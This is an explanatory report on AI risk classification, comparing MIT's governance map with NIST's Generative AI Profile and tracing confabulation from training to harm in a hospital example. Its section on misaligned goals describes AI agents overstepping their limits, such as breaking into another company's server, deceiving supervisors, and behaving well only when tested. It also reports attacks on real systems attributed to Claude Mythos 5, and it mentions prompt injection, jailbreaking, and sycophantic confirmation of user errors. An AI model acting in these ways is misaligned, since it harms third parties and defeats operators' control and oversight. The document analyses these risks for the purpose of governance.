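The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also extended its work to laws, regulations and standards. Its *AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents, as they stood on March 23, 2026, from AGORA, an archive belonging to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The team again used language models to sort the documents.

The team mostly dropped the Causal Taxonomy for this project. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) lists what the models coded: risks, actors, industry sectors, stages of the AI lifecycle, legislative status and the technical scope of the AI systems. Entity and intent are not on the list, and lifecycle stages replace the simple division into before and after deployment. That choice makes sense for laws, because a regulator wants to know which companies a rule binds and at what point in their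 work, and a law can require a safety test without specifying what causes the danger.

The evidence on accuracy is limited so far. In a pilot, CSET and the MIT team compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. A systematic validation is still under way. Most of the documents come from the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere. At least one label, governance failure, has already proved unreliable. The models put it among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against using that result because the models did not interpret the term well enough.

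## The twelve risks in the NIST Generative AI Profile

The NIST Generative AI Profile is far shorter than the MIT database, with twelve definitions that fit on two pages. NIST wrote them itself, so an analyst does not have to reconcile the wording of 74 source documents. But the twelve categories do not separate hazards of the model from hazards of its deployment. NIST sorts them only once, in a footnote, and that sorting is clearly right for only one of the five test cases.

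### What a profile is and how NIST wrote this one

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives advice on managing the risks of any AI system. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each divided into categories and subcategories. Each subcategory describes a practice that a well-run organisation should have in place. Under Govern 1.1, for example, the organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements for its AI. A profile works out what the subcategories mean for one setting or technology. NIST calls the Generative AI Profile "cross-sectoral" because many industries use the technology, so a hospital and a bank get the same advice.

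President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST write a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST ran an open working group online and, in its April 2024 draft, credited the group with identifying the twelve risks. The public could comment until June 2, and NIST released the final version on July 26.

The working group dealt with only four subjects: governance, content provenance (records of where a text or image came from), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. NIST's suggested actions mostly follow these subjects. A hazard may therefore have few suggested actions because the group didn't cover it, rather than because the hazard is small.

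Each action has a number, a short text and one or more risk tags. Action GV-1.3-003, for instance, is for organisations to prepare a test plan before they develop a highly capable model, and its tags are weapons information and information security. Someone who has logged a hazard can search the tables for the matching tag to find possible safeguards. However, one action has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the twelve risks.

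The tables are less helpful about who should take each action, because they list the responsible roles only once per subcategory. NIST itself notes that an action for developers may not be relevant to deployers. Under Govern 1.4, one action is to have policies and mechanisms that stop a system from generating illegal sexual images, and another is to publish an acceptable use policy. The table lists development, deployment and oversight as the roles for both, although an operator can write a usage policy on its own and stopping the images may require changing the model.

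### Status in December 2026

The profile remained in place after President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. The plan doesn't mention the profile, but if NIST applied the same instruction to it, at least three of the twelve categories might need rewriting: information integrity, harmful bias, and environmental impacts.

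By mid-2026, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" and still listed the Generative AI Profile. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The new profile would not replace the generative AI one.

Newer NIST documents can be hard to recognise because they call AI "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use this phrase in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so it does not mean that the systems are superhuman. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on September 30, 2026, still links to the framework under the old name. No revised framework or profile seems to have appeared by December 2026,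 so the July 2024 text remains current.

### The twelve categories

The table shortens NIST's definitions. The last two columns, which are not from NIST, apply the safety engineering terms and the substitution test from earlier.

| Category | Definition | What the name refers to | Where the source lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design abilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A hazard (a capability) | Model |
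| 2. Confabulation | Confident false content that may mislead users | A hazard (a behaviour) | Model |
| 3. Dangerous, violent, or hateful content | Easier production of violent or threatening content and of advice on self-harm or crime; difficulty controlling exposure to hateful content | A hazard (an output) | Model and the filters around it |
| 4. Data privacy | Effects of leaking, misusing or de-anonymising personal data | A harm | Model for memorised data, deployment for data the product collects |
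| 5. Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the computing that training and use require | A harm | Computing for both training and use |
| 6. Harmful bias or homogenization | Stronger social biases, worse performance for some groups or languages, overly uniform output | A hazard and a harm | Mostly model |
| 7. Human-AI configuration | Arrangements in which people over-rely on AI, avoid it needlessly, treat it as human or become attached to it | A cause | Deployment |
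| 8. Information integrity | Easier creation and spread of content that mixes fact with fiction or could serve disinformation | Something that can suffer harm | Model, often together with a malicious user |
| 9. Information security | Easier cyberattacks with AI's help; new ways to attack AI systems | Something that can suffer harm | Model for help with attacks, interaction for prompt injection |
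| 10. Intellectual property | Easier copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets, plagiarism | Something that can suffer harm | Model for memorised work, users for other copying |
| 11. Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content | Easier production of abusive imagery, including sexual images of children and intimate images of adults without their consent | A hazard (an output) | Model, often together with a malicious user |
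| 12. Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted components from other suppliers | A cause | Supply chain, which feeds both model and deployment |

Only three categories (weapons, confabulation and human-AI configuration) have a source on one side alone.

NIST labels each risk by its "outcome, object, or source", so some are risks "to" something and others are risks "of" or "from" something. It doesn't mark which is which, though most are easy to guess. For example, environmental impacts are an outcome, intellectual property is an object (the thing that might be harmed), and value chain and component integration is a source.

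This mixture can split one flaw between two categories. A model that reproduces text memorised in training creates a data privacy risk if the text is a phone number and an intellectual property risk if it is a chapter of a novel. NIST notes this connection in its section on intellectual property. An analyst who works only from the twelve names could log two hazards, send one to the privacy officer and the other to the lawyers, and never ask the developer about memorisation, which causes both.

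The mixture can also put unlike hazards in one category. Information security covers both the use of AI to write malware and attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection. Training a model to refuse requests for malware does not protect an email assistant from instructions hidden in an email. In November, NIST (2026) announced a more detailed draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It concentrates on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and sorts attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft is open for comment until December 18.

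Some causes of risk, such as jailbreaking, have no category of their own. NIST describes jailbreaking under dangerous content and notes that it also matters for weapons, privacy, security and obscene content. A team that divides the twelve categories among its members could easily test jailbreaks only for violent content.

Six of the definitions contain the word "eased" or "lowered", as in "eased access" to weapons information, which implies a comparison with what people could do without generative AI. A chatbot's answer about a pathogen is therefore outside the weapons category if a search engine would have helped just as much. NIST recognises the general issue in a footnote on bias, writing that harm "presumes some baseline scenario" that gets worse. But the baseline changes as technology improves, and an analyst has to choose one. A new model may add hardly any danger compared with last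 year's models, but a lot compared with a library.

The list also leaves out risks that generative AI shares with other AI and doesn't make worse. During the comment period, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) urged NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of older AI risks rather than as a different kind. NIST's answer in practice is that the general framework still applies, so the profile was never meant to be complete by itself. Anyone who takes hazards from the profile alone may miss ones that NIST assumed the framework already covered.

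### Four dimensions that NIST describes but does not apply

Before the list, NIST names four ways in which the risks can differ:

- Lifecycle stage: a risk can arise in design, development, deployment, operation or decommissioning.
- Scope: it can exist in an individual model or system, in a particular application, or in a wider "ecosystem" such as the labour market.
- Source: it can come from the design, training or operation of the model, from inputs or outputs, from human behaviour, or from the interaction between a person and an AI system.
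- Time scale: it can appear abruptly or over a long period.

These are good questions to ask about a hazard. Prompt injection and over-reliance both arise in operation, in a particular application. Prompt injection comes from an input and usually happens abruptly, while over-reliance comes from the interaction between people and the system and grows as users get used to a tool that is usually right. These differences suggest different safeguards, such as limits on what the assistant reads for prompt injection and periodic checks on its users for over-reliance.

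NIST does not place any of the twelve categories on the four dimensions, explaining that a risk's position depends on the model, the system and the use. That is a fair reason given how broad the categories are. For example, data privacy risks arise in development when a company collects personal details for training, and in operation when the model reveals them, so no single lifecycle stage would fit. With narrower categories, NIST could have specified most of the positions.

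The source dimension comes closest to a division between model and deployment. The corresponding passage of the April draft covered lifecycle, scope and time but not source, so NIST seems to have added it late. The draft also mentioned only systems and ecosystems as levels of scope, and the final version added models.

Neither addition is enough to determine where a hazard belongs. The scope dimension groups "individual model or system levels" together, so a flaw in the weights and a flaw in the product's access rules can have the same scope. The source dimension groups a model's operation with its design and training, although a hospital may run a model that another company designed and trained. NIST observes that model- or system-level risks may need different remedies from application-level risks, so an analyst would want to know the level of each risk.

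### Footnote 5

NIST groups the twelve risks only in the profile's fifth footnote. In April 2024, it asked the public whether to divide the list into technical or model risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks. In the final version, NIST kept the main list undivided and offered the three groups in the footnote as "one possible way" for organisations to categorise the risks further. It derived the groups partly from the interim International AI Safety Report.

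| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Technical or model risks (malfunction) | Confabulation; harmful bias and homogenization; data privacy; dangerous or violent recommendations; value chain and component integration |
| Misuse by humans | Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content; information security; CBRN information or capabilities; information integrity; human-AI configuration; data privacy |
| Ecosystem or societal risks | Data privacy; environmental; intellectual property |

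The groups still use the April draft's name "dangerous or violent recommendations". NIST changed it to "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" in the final list when it moved hateful content there from a category called "toxicity, bias, and homogenization". The old name causes little confusion, since both categories are in the technical group, but it suggests that NIST drew up the groups for the draft list and did not fully update them.

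That would also explain why human-AI configuration is grouped under misuse, which is the strangest placement. A doctor who trusts a false summary is not misusing the tool in any ordinary sense, and neither is a lonely person who becomes attached to a chatbot. In April, however, NIST defined the category to include "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans". By July, NIST had moved those words to the discussion of where risks come from, and the remaining definition was mostly about people who trust AI too much, too little or in the wrong way. NIST probably left the category in the misuse group after removing the reason for putting it there.

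Data privacy appears in all three groups. Each placement is defensible, because a model can leak personal data it memorised, a criminal can use a model to work out somebody's address, and developers across the industry can collect personal data without consent. These are separate hazards with different sources, so the category needs splitting. Its presence in every group indicates this but doesn't show where the divisions should be.

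The name "technical / model risks" suggests that an analyst could still use the footnote to separate model hazards from deployment hazards. The table compares NIST's groups with the results of the earlier tests.

| Hazard | NIST category | Group in footnote 5 | Source by the earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confabulation | Technical or model | Model |
| Leakage of memorised personal data | Data privacy | All three | Model |
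| Prompt injection | Information security | Misuse | Interaction |
| Over-reliance by users | Human-AI configuration | Misuse | Deployment |
| Help with weapons | CBRN information or capabilities | Misuse | Model |

Confabulation is the only clear match, and even there NIST changed its explanation of the cause. In the draft, NIST described confabulation as "not an inherent flaw" of language models, but in the final version it described it as a natural result of their design.

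The groups don't separate risks that come from the model from risks that come from its deployment. NIST puts help with weapons under misuse because a person has to want the weapon, but the knowledge is in the model's weights and is copied with them. The MIT team's causal codes have the same problem, since they mostly record the terrorist as the cause. Classifying prompt injection as misuse accounts for the attacker but leaves out the model's weakness and the product that exposes the model to strangers' text.

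The footnote also has no group for ordinary mistakes by an operator. Suppose a hospital gives its summary tool access to every patient's file when it needs only one ward's. The model hasn't malfunctioned, nobody has misused it yet, and the problem isn't societal. An analyst would have to force the mistake into the technical group, next to flaws that only the developer can remove. The nearest category there, value chain and component integration, covers what the hospital buys from suppliers, not how it configures what it bought.

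The groups in NIST's footnote are a reasonable guide to whom to consult: engineers for malfunctions, security staff for misuse, and policy staff for effects on society. But an analyst shouldn't use them to fill in the "source" column of a hazard log, because NIST never presented them as a division between model and deployment and acknowledges that some risks cut across them.

### Misaligned goals and deception

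The April 2024 draft of the profile included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive or obfuscating behaviour by AI systems under human-AI configuration. Both are among the clearest examples of model-intrinsic hazards, but the final version, in July, omitted them. NIST probably removed them because it had decided to leave out speculative risks, as the final version adds a sentence limiting the list to risks with existing evidence.

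The profile has no category for a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, misleads the people who supervise it, behaves well only when it detects a test, or gets around restrictions to finish a task. The MIT repository has a separate subdomain for such hazards (7.1). The closest entry in the profile is confabulation, where NIST notes that a language model could falsely assert that it is human. NIST classes this deception as false output and does not suggest that a model might deceive for a purpose.

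NIST was less strict about weapons. Its discussion of them begins "In the future", and it acknowledges that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it describes. It also cites research on models from 2024 or earlier, which gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning biological attacks. Anthropic's 2026 report shows that biological misuse has since occurred in real use, but not how much the models would have helped.

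Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real systems in 2026 showed that misaligned behaviour is no longer speculative. By October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were jointly giving advice on this type of hazard.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An agent that breaks into another company's server because that seems a quick way to finish its task has therefore caused a control incident. A file leak caused by a prompt injection does not count, because an attacker directed it. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented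 a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking, since an agent could also make unauthorised payments or move machinery. It can also involve human error, as in the agencies' example of an agent that exploits a misconfiguration somebody else introduced.

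This definition comes much closer to capturing a model-intrinsic hazard than anything in the profile, but it still applies to the whole system. The agencies describe an agent as at least one model plus the scaffolding that gives it tools. An agent might exceed its instructions because of how its model was trained, or because the scaffolding dropped the part of the instructions that set the limits. Both would be control incidents, and an analyst would need to swap the model or the scaffolding to find out which was responsible.

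NIST's groupings have not settled since 2024. Footnote 5 puts malfunction and misuse in separate groups. According to MeriTalk's November 2026 news report *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering incident guidance with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another that combines misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This division may suit people responding to an emergency, who first need to know whether they are under attack, but it would be a poor basis for finding hazards because misuse and malfunction usually call for different safeguards.

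### The case for requiring evidence

A standards body has good reasons to list only risks it has evidence for. People can imagine any number of ways for AI to go wrong, and requiring evidence lets a public working group choose among them without depending on who argues most forcefully. Entries based on evidence are also easier to use. A hospital can look at documented false summaries, work out what they have in common and test its own tool for them. In 2024 the same hospital would have had little idea how to test for a model with hidden aims, and trying might have taken time away from checking summaries.

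Credibility also matters, because the profile is voluntary. Companies that doubted its more speculative entries might have ignored the ordinary ones too.

These arguments are stronger for choosing which hazards to work on than for choosing which to record. Weak evidence is a reason to give a hazard a low or uncertain probability, but that step comes after hazard identification. Recording a hazard adds only a line to the log, while leaving it out can mean that nobody looks for the evidence. For example, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 analysed accidents far worse than any that American nuclear power plants had yet had. NIST could have kept its twelve risks unchanged and added a short, clearly labelled list of hazards that still lacked evidence.

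The evidence rule would also be less harmful if NIST updated the list often. NIST promised to add risks in future revisions as evidence for them appeared, and there is now enough evidence to add uninstructed actions by AI agents. Until then, an analyst who uses the profile for a product that acts by itself, such as a coding agent, should add this risk to their own list. The October definition of a control incident is a reasonable starting point, with one entry for the model's tendency to exceed its instructions and another for the access that would let it do so.

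## Confabulation traced from training to harm

Of NIST's twelve risk categories, confabulation looks most like a property of the model, and the theory of why it happens largely supports that view. But deployment strongly affects how often false statements appear, and it affects whether they harm anyone even more.

### What NIST means by the word

NIST defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The definition also covers output that departs from the input, such as a summary that lists a drug that isn't in the patient's record, and output that contradicts something the model wrote earlier.

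Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, it means an answer that the model lacks the knowledge to support, so that it tends to change each time someone repeats the question. A model that has learned a popular misconception will give the same wrong answer every time, which is confabulation under NIST's definition but not the narrower one. A hospital that tests its tool for confabulation by asking each question twice will therefore miss the errors that stay the same.

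NIST calls confabulation a natural result of how generative models are designed. These models produce output that approximates the statistical distribution of their training data, and a likely next word can make a statement false. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain which facts a model will get wrong, or how often.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well will invent things, even in an idealised case where the training text contains no falsehoods and the world never changes.

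Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A good predictor is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to sentences such as one about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a calibrated model has to produce them at about the same rate. But the model can't tell which lunches missing from its training text really happened, and nearly all the lunches it could make up are false.

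Kalai and Vempala estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 10 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 10%. Likewise, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how much is missing from that text, and after pretraining the model should invent facts at about that rate or higher. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

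In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

The result covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong. They also found none for it to invent books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in many places. Models were notorious for inventing references at the time, so the problem must have had some other cause, such as a network too small to store every title. This part of the theory has held up fairly well. Gubailovsky, writing in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*,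 reports a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references.

### The bound on errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They compare two tasks, producing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Producing one is at least as hard, because a model that writes only valid statements must in effect have rejected all the invalid ones. Their main result is a lower limit on the error rate of any pretrained model:

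err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the share of the model's output that is wrong.
- **err_iiv** is how often the model misjudges whether a statement is valid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half of the test statements are valid ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
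- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the source of the training text.

A model that has never seen a person's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies half of the test statements, and δ is zero because it accepts nothing. The limit is 2 × ½ − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

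Now suppose the model always answers "I don't know", which counts as valid, although the source text always gives the date. The model never makes an error. It still rejects the right date, so err_iiv is still one half, but it puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the source. That makes δ equal to 1, and the limit drops just below zero, so it no longer rules out any error rate. A model can therefore avoid errors on facts it can't learn, but only by being badly calibrated.

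The proof treats accepted and rejected statements separately. Each error that the model accepts makes up more than 1/|E| of its output but only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepted errors are at least twice as common in the output as in the test. A calibrated model has to produce rejected statements about as often as the source does. Among these, valid statements have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, which is small, and errors make up the rest.

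Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training usually makes improvements that simple.

Language models can make errors even when the question contains everything needed to answer it. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which can make individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

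Kalai and colleagues limit their conclusion to base models, which have only been pretrained. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. NIST's phrase "natural result" therefore fairly describes base models. Almost everyone uses models that have been trained much further, so something else has to explain why the problem persists in those models.

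### Why tests that reward guessing sustain it

Kalai and colleagues attribute this to tests that reward guessing, which developers use to choose and tune models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has one chance in 365 of a point, and a model that admits ignorance has none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

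*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, updates the earlier work. One of its comparisons uses two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Before that instruction, it had left questions unanswered that it could sometimes guess correctly.

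The same scoring can discourage developers from adopting a fix that works. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when wrong answers carried a one-point penalty.

One proposal is to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. None of the four models tested applied this threshold well. With penalties of three or nine points, all of them scored below zero without the fix, so a program that always declined to answer would have beaten them.

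On this account, training still causes the tendency to confabulate, so the tendency remains a property of the model. But operators can also apply part of the remedy, because the models declined to answer more often when their instructions stated a higher penalty for errors.

### Objections to the theory

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that incentives affect hallucination only superficially. It claims that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) has to fill gaps in its data to keep its text coherent, and that only an added component that checks the model's claims can eliminate hallucination. The first claim is close to what Kalai and colleagues prove for base models without assuming a transformer. The second is less convincing as an account of how much training can achieve, because GPT-5-mini and o4-mini give about the same number of correct answers but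 have very different error rates. However, no leading model has reached an error rate of zero on a hard test.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a stronger claim, from a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer, and prove that no language model can avoid it on every input. Under this definition, "I don't know" would presumably count as a hallucination too. The proof is therefore less discouraging than it sounds, because a doctor would much rather read "I don't know" than an invented allergy.

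*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes another cause. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained this way can learn to confirm a user's mistake, even when it has the right information.

The definition of a fact is another weak point. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the training text can contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it wrote something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The mathematics therefore concerns faithfulness to a body of text, which is the same as truth only if that text is complete and correct.

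Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to confabulation, a model's ignorance and its incentive to guess, but don't measure them separately. The distinction matters in practice because ignorance calls for better data or a search tool, while guessing calls for different rewards. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate the two by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, and only the honest reply differs.

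The most important limit for a hospital is that Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model must add false details when it summarises a document it has been given. Someone can check the summary against the document and discard the bad ones. NIST's main example of confabulation is a summary of patient information, so its explanation of the cause does not fit its own example very well. Models do make such errors, but the hospital can check the summary against the patient's record, which nobody can do for an unlisted birthday.

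### Rates in 2026

A model's confabulation rate depends on the task, whether the model can search, whether it may decline to answer, and which denominator the tester uses.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Models answer from memory and may decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. It requires citations for most subjects and counts a claim as hallucinated if its source does not exist or does not support it.

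| Test | Conditions | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | No search, may decline | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% of questions not answered correctly |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | No search, may decline | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% of questions not answered correctly |
| HalluHard | No search | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 60% |
| HalluHard | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 30% |

The two tests measure different things, so their results don't show that Gemini 4 Argon is fifteen times as reliable as Claude Opus 4.5. HalluHard is also deliberately difficult, and the models it tested are now about a year old. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, an older test about well-documented subjects, the GPT-5 models had already got down to around 1% without search.

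A model can answer the most questions correctly and still give more wrong answers than another model. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. An operator who chose Claude Fable 5.1 for its accuracy would get more than four times as many false answers as with Gemini 4 Carbon, at least on questions like these.

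Models have improved quickly on this test. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

A model can hallucinate less by declining to answer more questions, but this makes it less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave acceptable answers equally often, but Llama declined far more often and so hallucinated on 30% of the questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. Some other models declined about half of all questions. A hospital tool that declined to summarise half its patients' records would hallucinate less, but clinicians would probably not use it.

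Search reduces wrong or non-existent citations by a larger proportion than it reduces unsupported claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives HalluHard's figures for research questions. With search, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 cited wrong or non-existent sources fell from 38.6% to 7%, while the rate of claims that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported claims were more common both with and without search, and they are harder for a reader to notice because the link works and leads to a real paper.

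CodingFleet, a less reliable source than the others, reports confabulation rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on Vectara's document summarisation test. A hospital could not learn from any of these figures how often its own tool makes a serious mistake about its patients.

### The hospital example in numbers

Some invented numbers for NIST's hospital example make it easier to see how the model and its deployment contribute to the harm.

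Suppose a tool writes 10,000 patient summaries, and 2% of them, or 200, contain a serious false statement. If clinicians catch 90% of these, 20 get through, and if they catch 60%, 80 get through. Halving the tool's error rate halves either figure.

| | Clinicians catch 60% | Clinicians catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of summaries are false | 80 get through | 20 get through |
| 1% of summaries are false | 40 get through | 10 get through |

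The number of uncaught errors is the number of summaries, times the share that are false, times the share of false ones that clinicians miss. Because these factors are multiplied, the errors can't be divided into a share due to the model and a share due to the checking, just as a field's area can't be divided into a share due to its length and a share due to its width. Either a perfect model or perfect checking would prevent every uncaught error, so if each were blamed for the errors that perfecting it would prevent, each would be responsible for all of them.

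A reduction in errors can't be divided between the model and the checking either. Suppose the hospital starts in the worst cell of the table, with 80 uncaught errors, and ends in the best, with 10. If it improves the model first, the new model removes 40 errors and the better checking removes 30. If it improves the checking first, the better checking removes 60 and the new model removes 10. The same two changes remove 70 errors in either order, but the share attributed to the new model depends on which change came first.

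Averaging the results from the two orders attributes 25 to the model and 45 to the checking. These figures would change if the hospital had started with different numbers, and they don't show where the harm comes from, though averaging may be a sensible way to divide credit between two departments.

The hospital can still measure and reduce each factor. Staff can estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of summaries with the full records. They can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in practice summaries and counting how many the clinicians find. The table then shows the effect of each improvement. For a hospital with 80 uncaught errors, raising the catch rate to 90% would prevent more of these than halving the model's error rate would.

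In practice, these factors also affect each other. NIST notes that automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems, can make the risks of confabulation worse. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, but clinicians trust it more and their catch rate falls from 90% to 80%. There are now 100 false summaries, and clinicians miss 20 of them, as many as before.

Even the 2% can't be attributed to the model alone. With the same weights, Claude Opus 4.5 had half the hallucination rate on HalluHard when it could search. The tendency to confabulate comes from the model, but how often it confabulates also depends on the product it is used in.

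### Three things under one word

People use "confabulation" and "hallucination" for a false output, for the false belief it causes, and sometimes for the harm that follows. Kalai and Vempala mention a case that includes all three. American lawyers submitted legal research containing invented cases, which they believed were real, and had to pay a $5,000 fine.

| | In the lawyers' case | In the hospital | How to measure it |
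|---|---|---|---|
| False output | The model writes up cases that never existed | The summary leaves out an allergy or invents one | Compare output with the record or another trusted source |
| False belief | The lawyers think the cases are real | The doctor accepts the summary | Observe users, or plant errors and see who notices |
| Harm | A fine | A patient has a reaction to a drug | Review incidents and patient outcomes |

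Each step can occur without the next. A doctor may spot the false statement, or believe it but prescribe a drug that happens to be harmless. A doctor can also form a false belief without any false output, for instance by misreading a correct summary.

The three also have different sources. The tendency to produce false output comes from the model. The false belief depends on how confident the text sounds, which the model partly determines, and on the user's workload, training and access to the record. The harm also depends on factors unrelated to AI, such as whether a pharmacist checks prescriptions for allergies. A team that logs only "confabulation" could reasonably assign the whole entry to the model's developer, who has no control over the pharmacist's checks.

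NIST's definition of confabulation covers the output and the possibility of a false belief, and its discussion adds wrong treatments. In the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues include harm in the definition itself. Their definition of false or misleading information (3.1) covers AI systems that generate or spread incorrect information, inaccurate beliefs in users, and the physical, emotional or material harm that people can suffer when they act on those beliefs.

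Companies' own warnings often cover much less of the path from training to harm. The statements that *Unmitigated?* files under subdomain 3.1 include one from the engineering company ABB, which traces hallucination to the "stochastic nature" of generative AI (its element of chance), and one from the security company Fortinet, which warns of content that appears correct but is factually inaccurate. Neither statement describes anyone believing the content or being harmed by it, yet both get the same label as a warning about an injured patient would.

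### Where the lists put each step

The definitions cover several steps of the chain, but both lists also have separate categories for some of those steps. The table traces one false statement in a patient summary.

| Step | MIT subdomain | NIST category |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact and tends to guess | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Confabulation |
| It writes a false statement | 3.1 False or misleading information | Confabulation |
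| A doctor accepts it without checking | 5.1 Over-reliance and unsafe use | Human-AI configuration |
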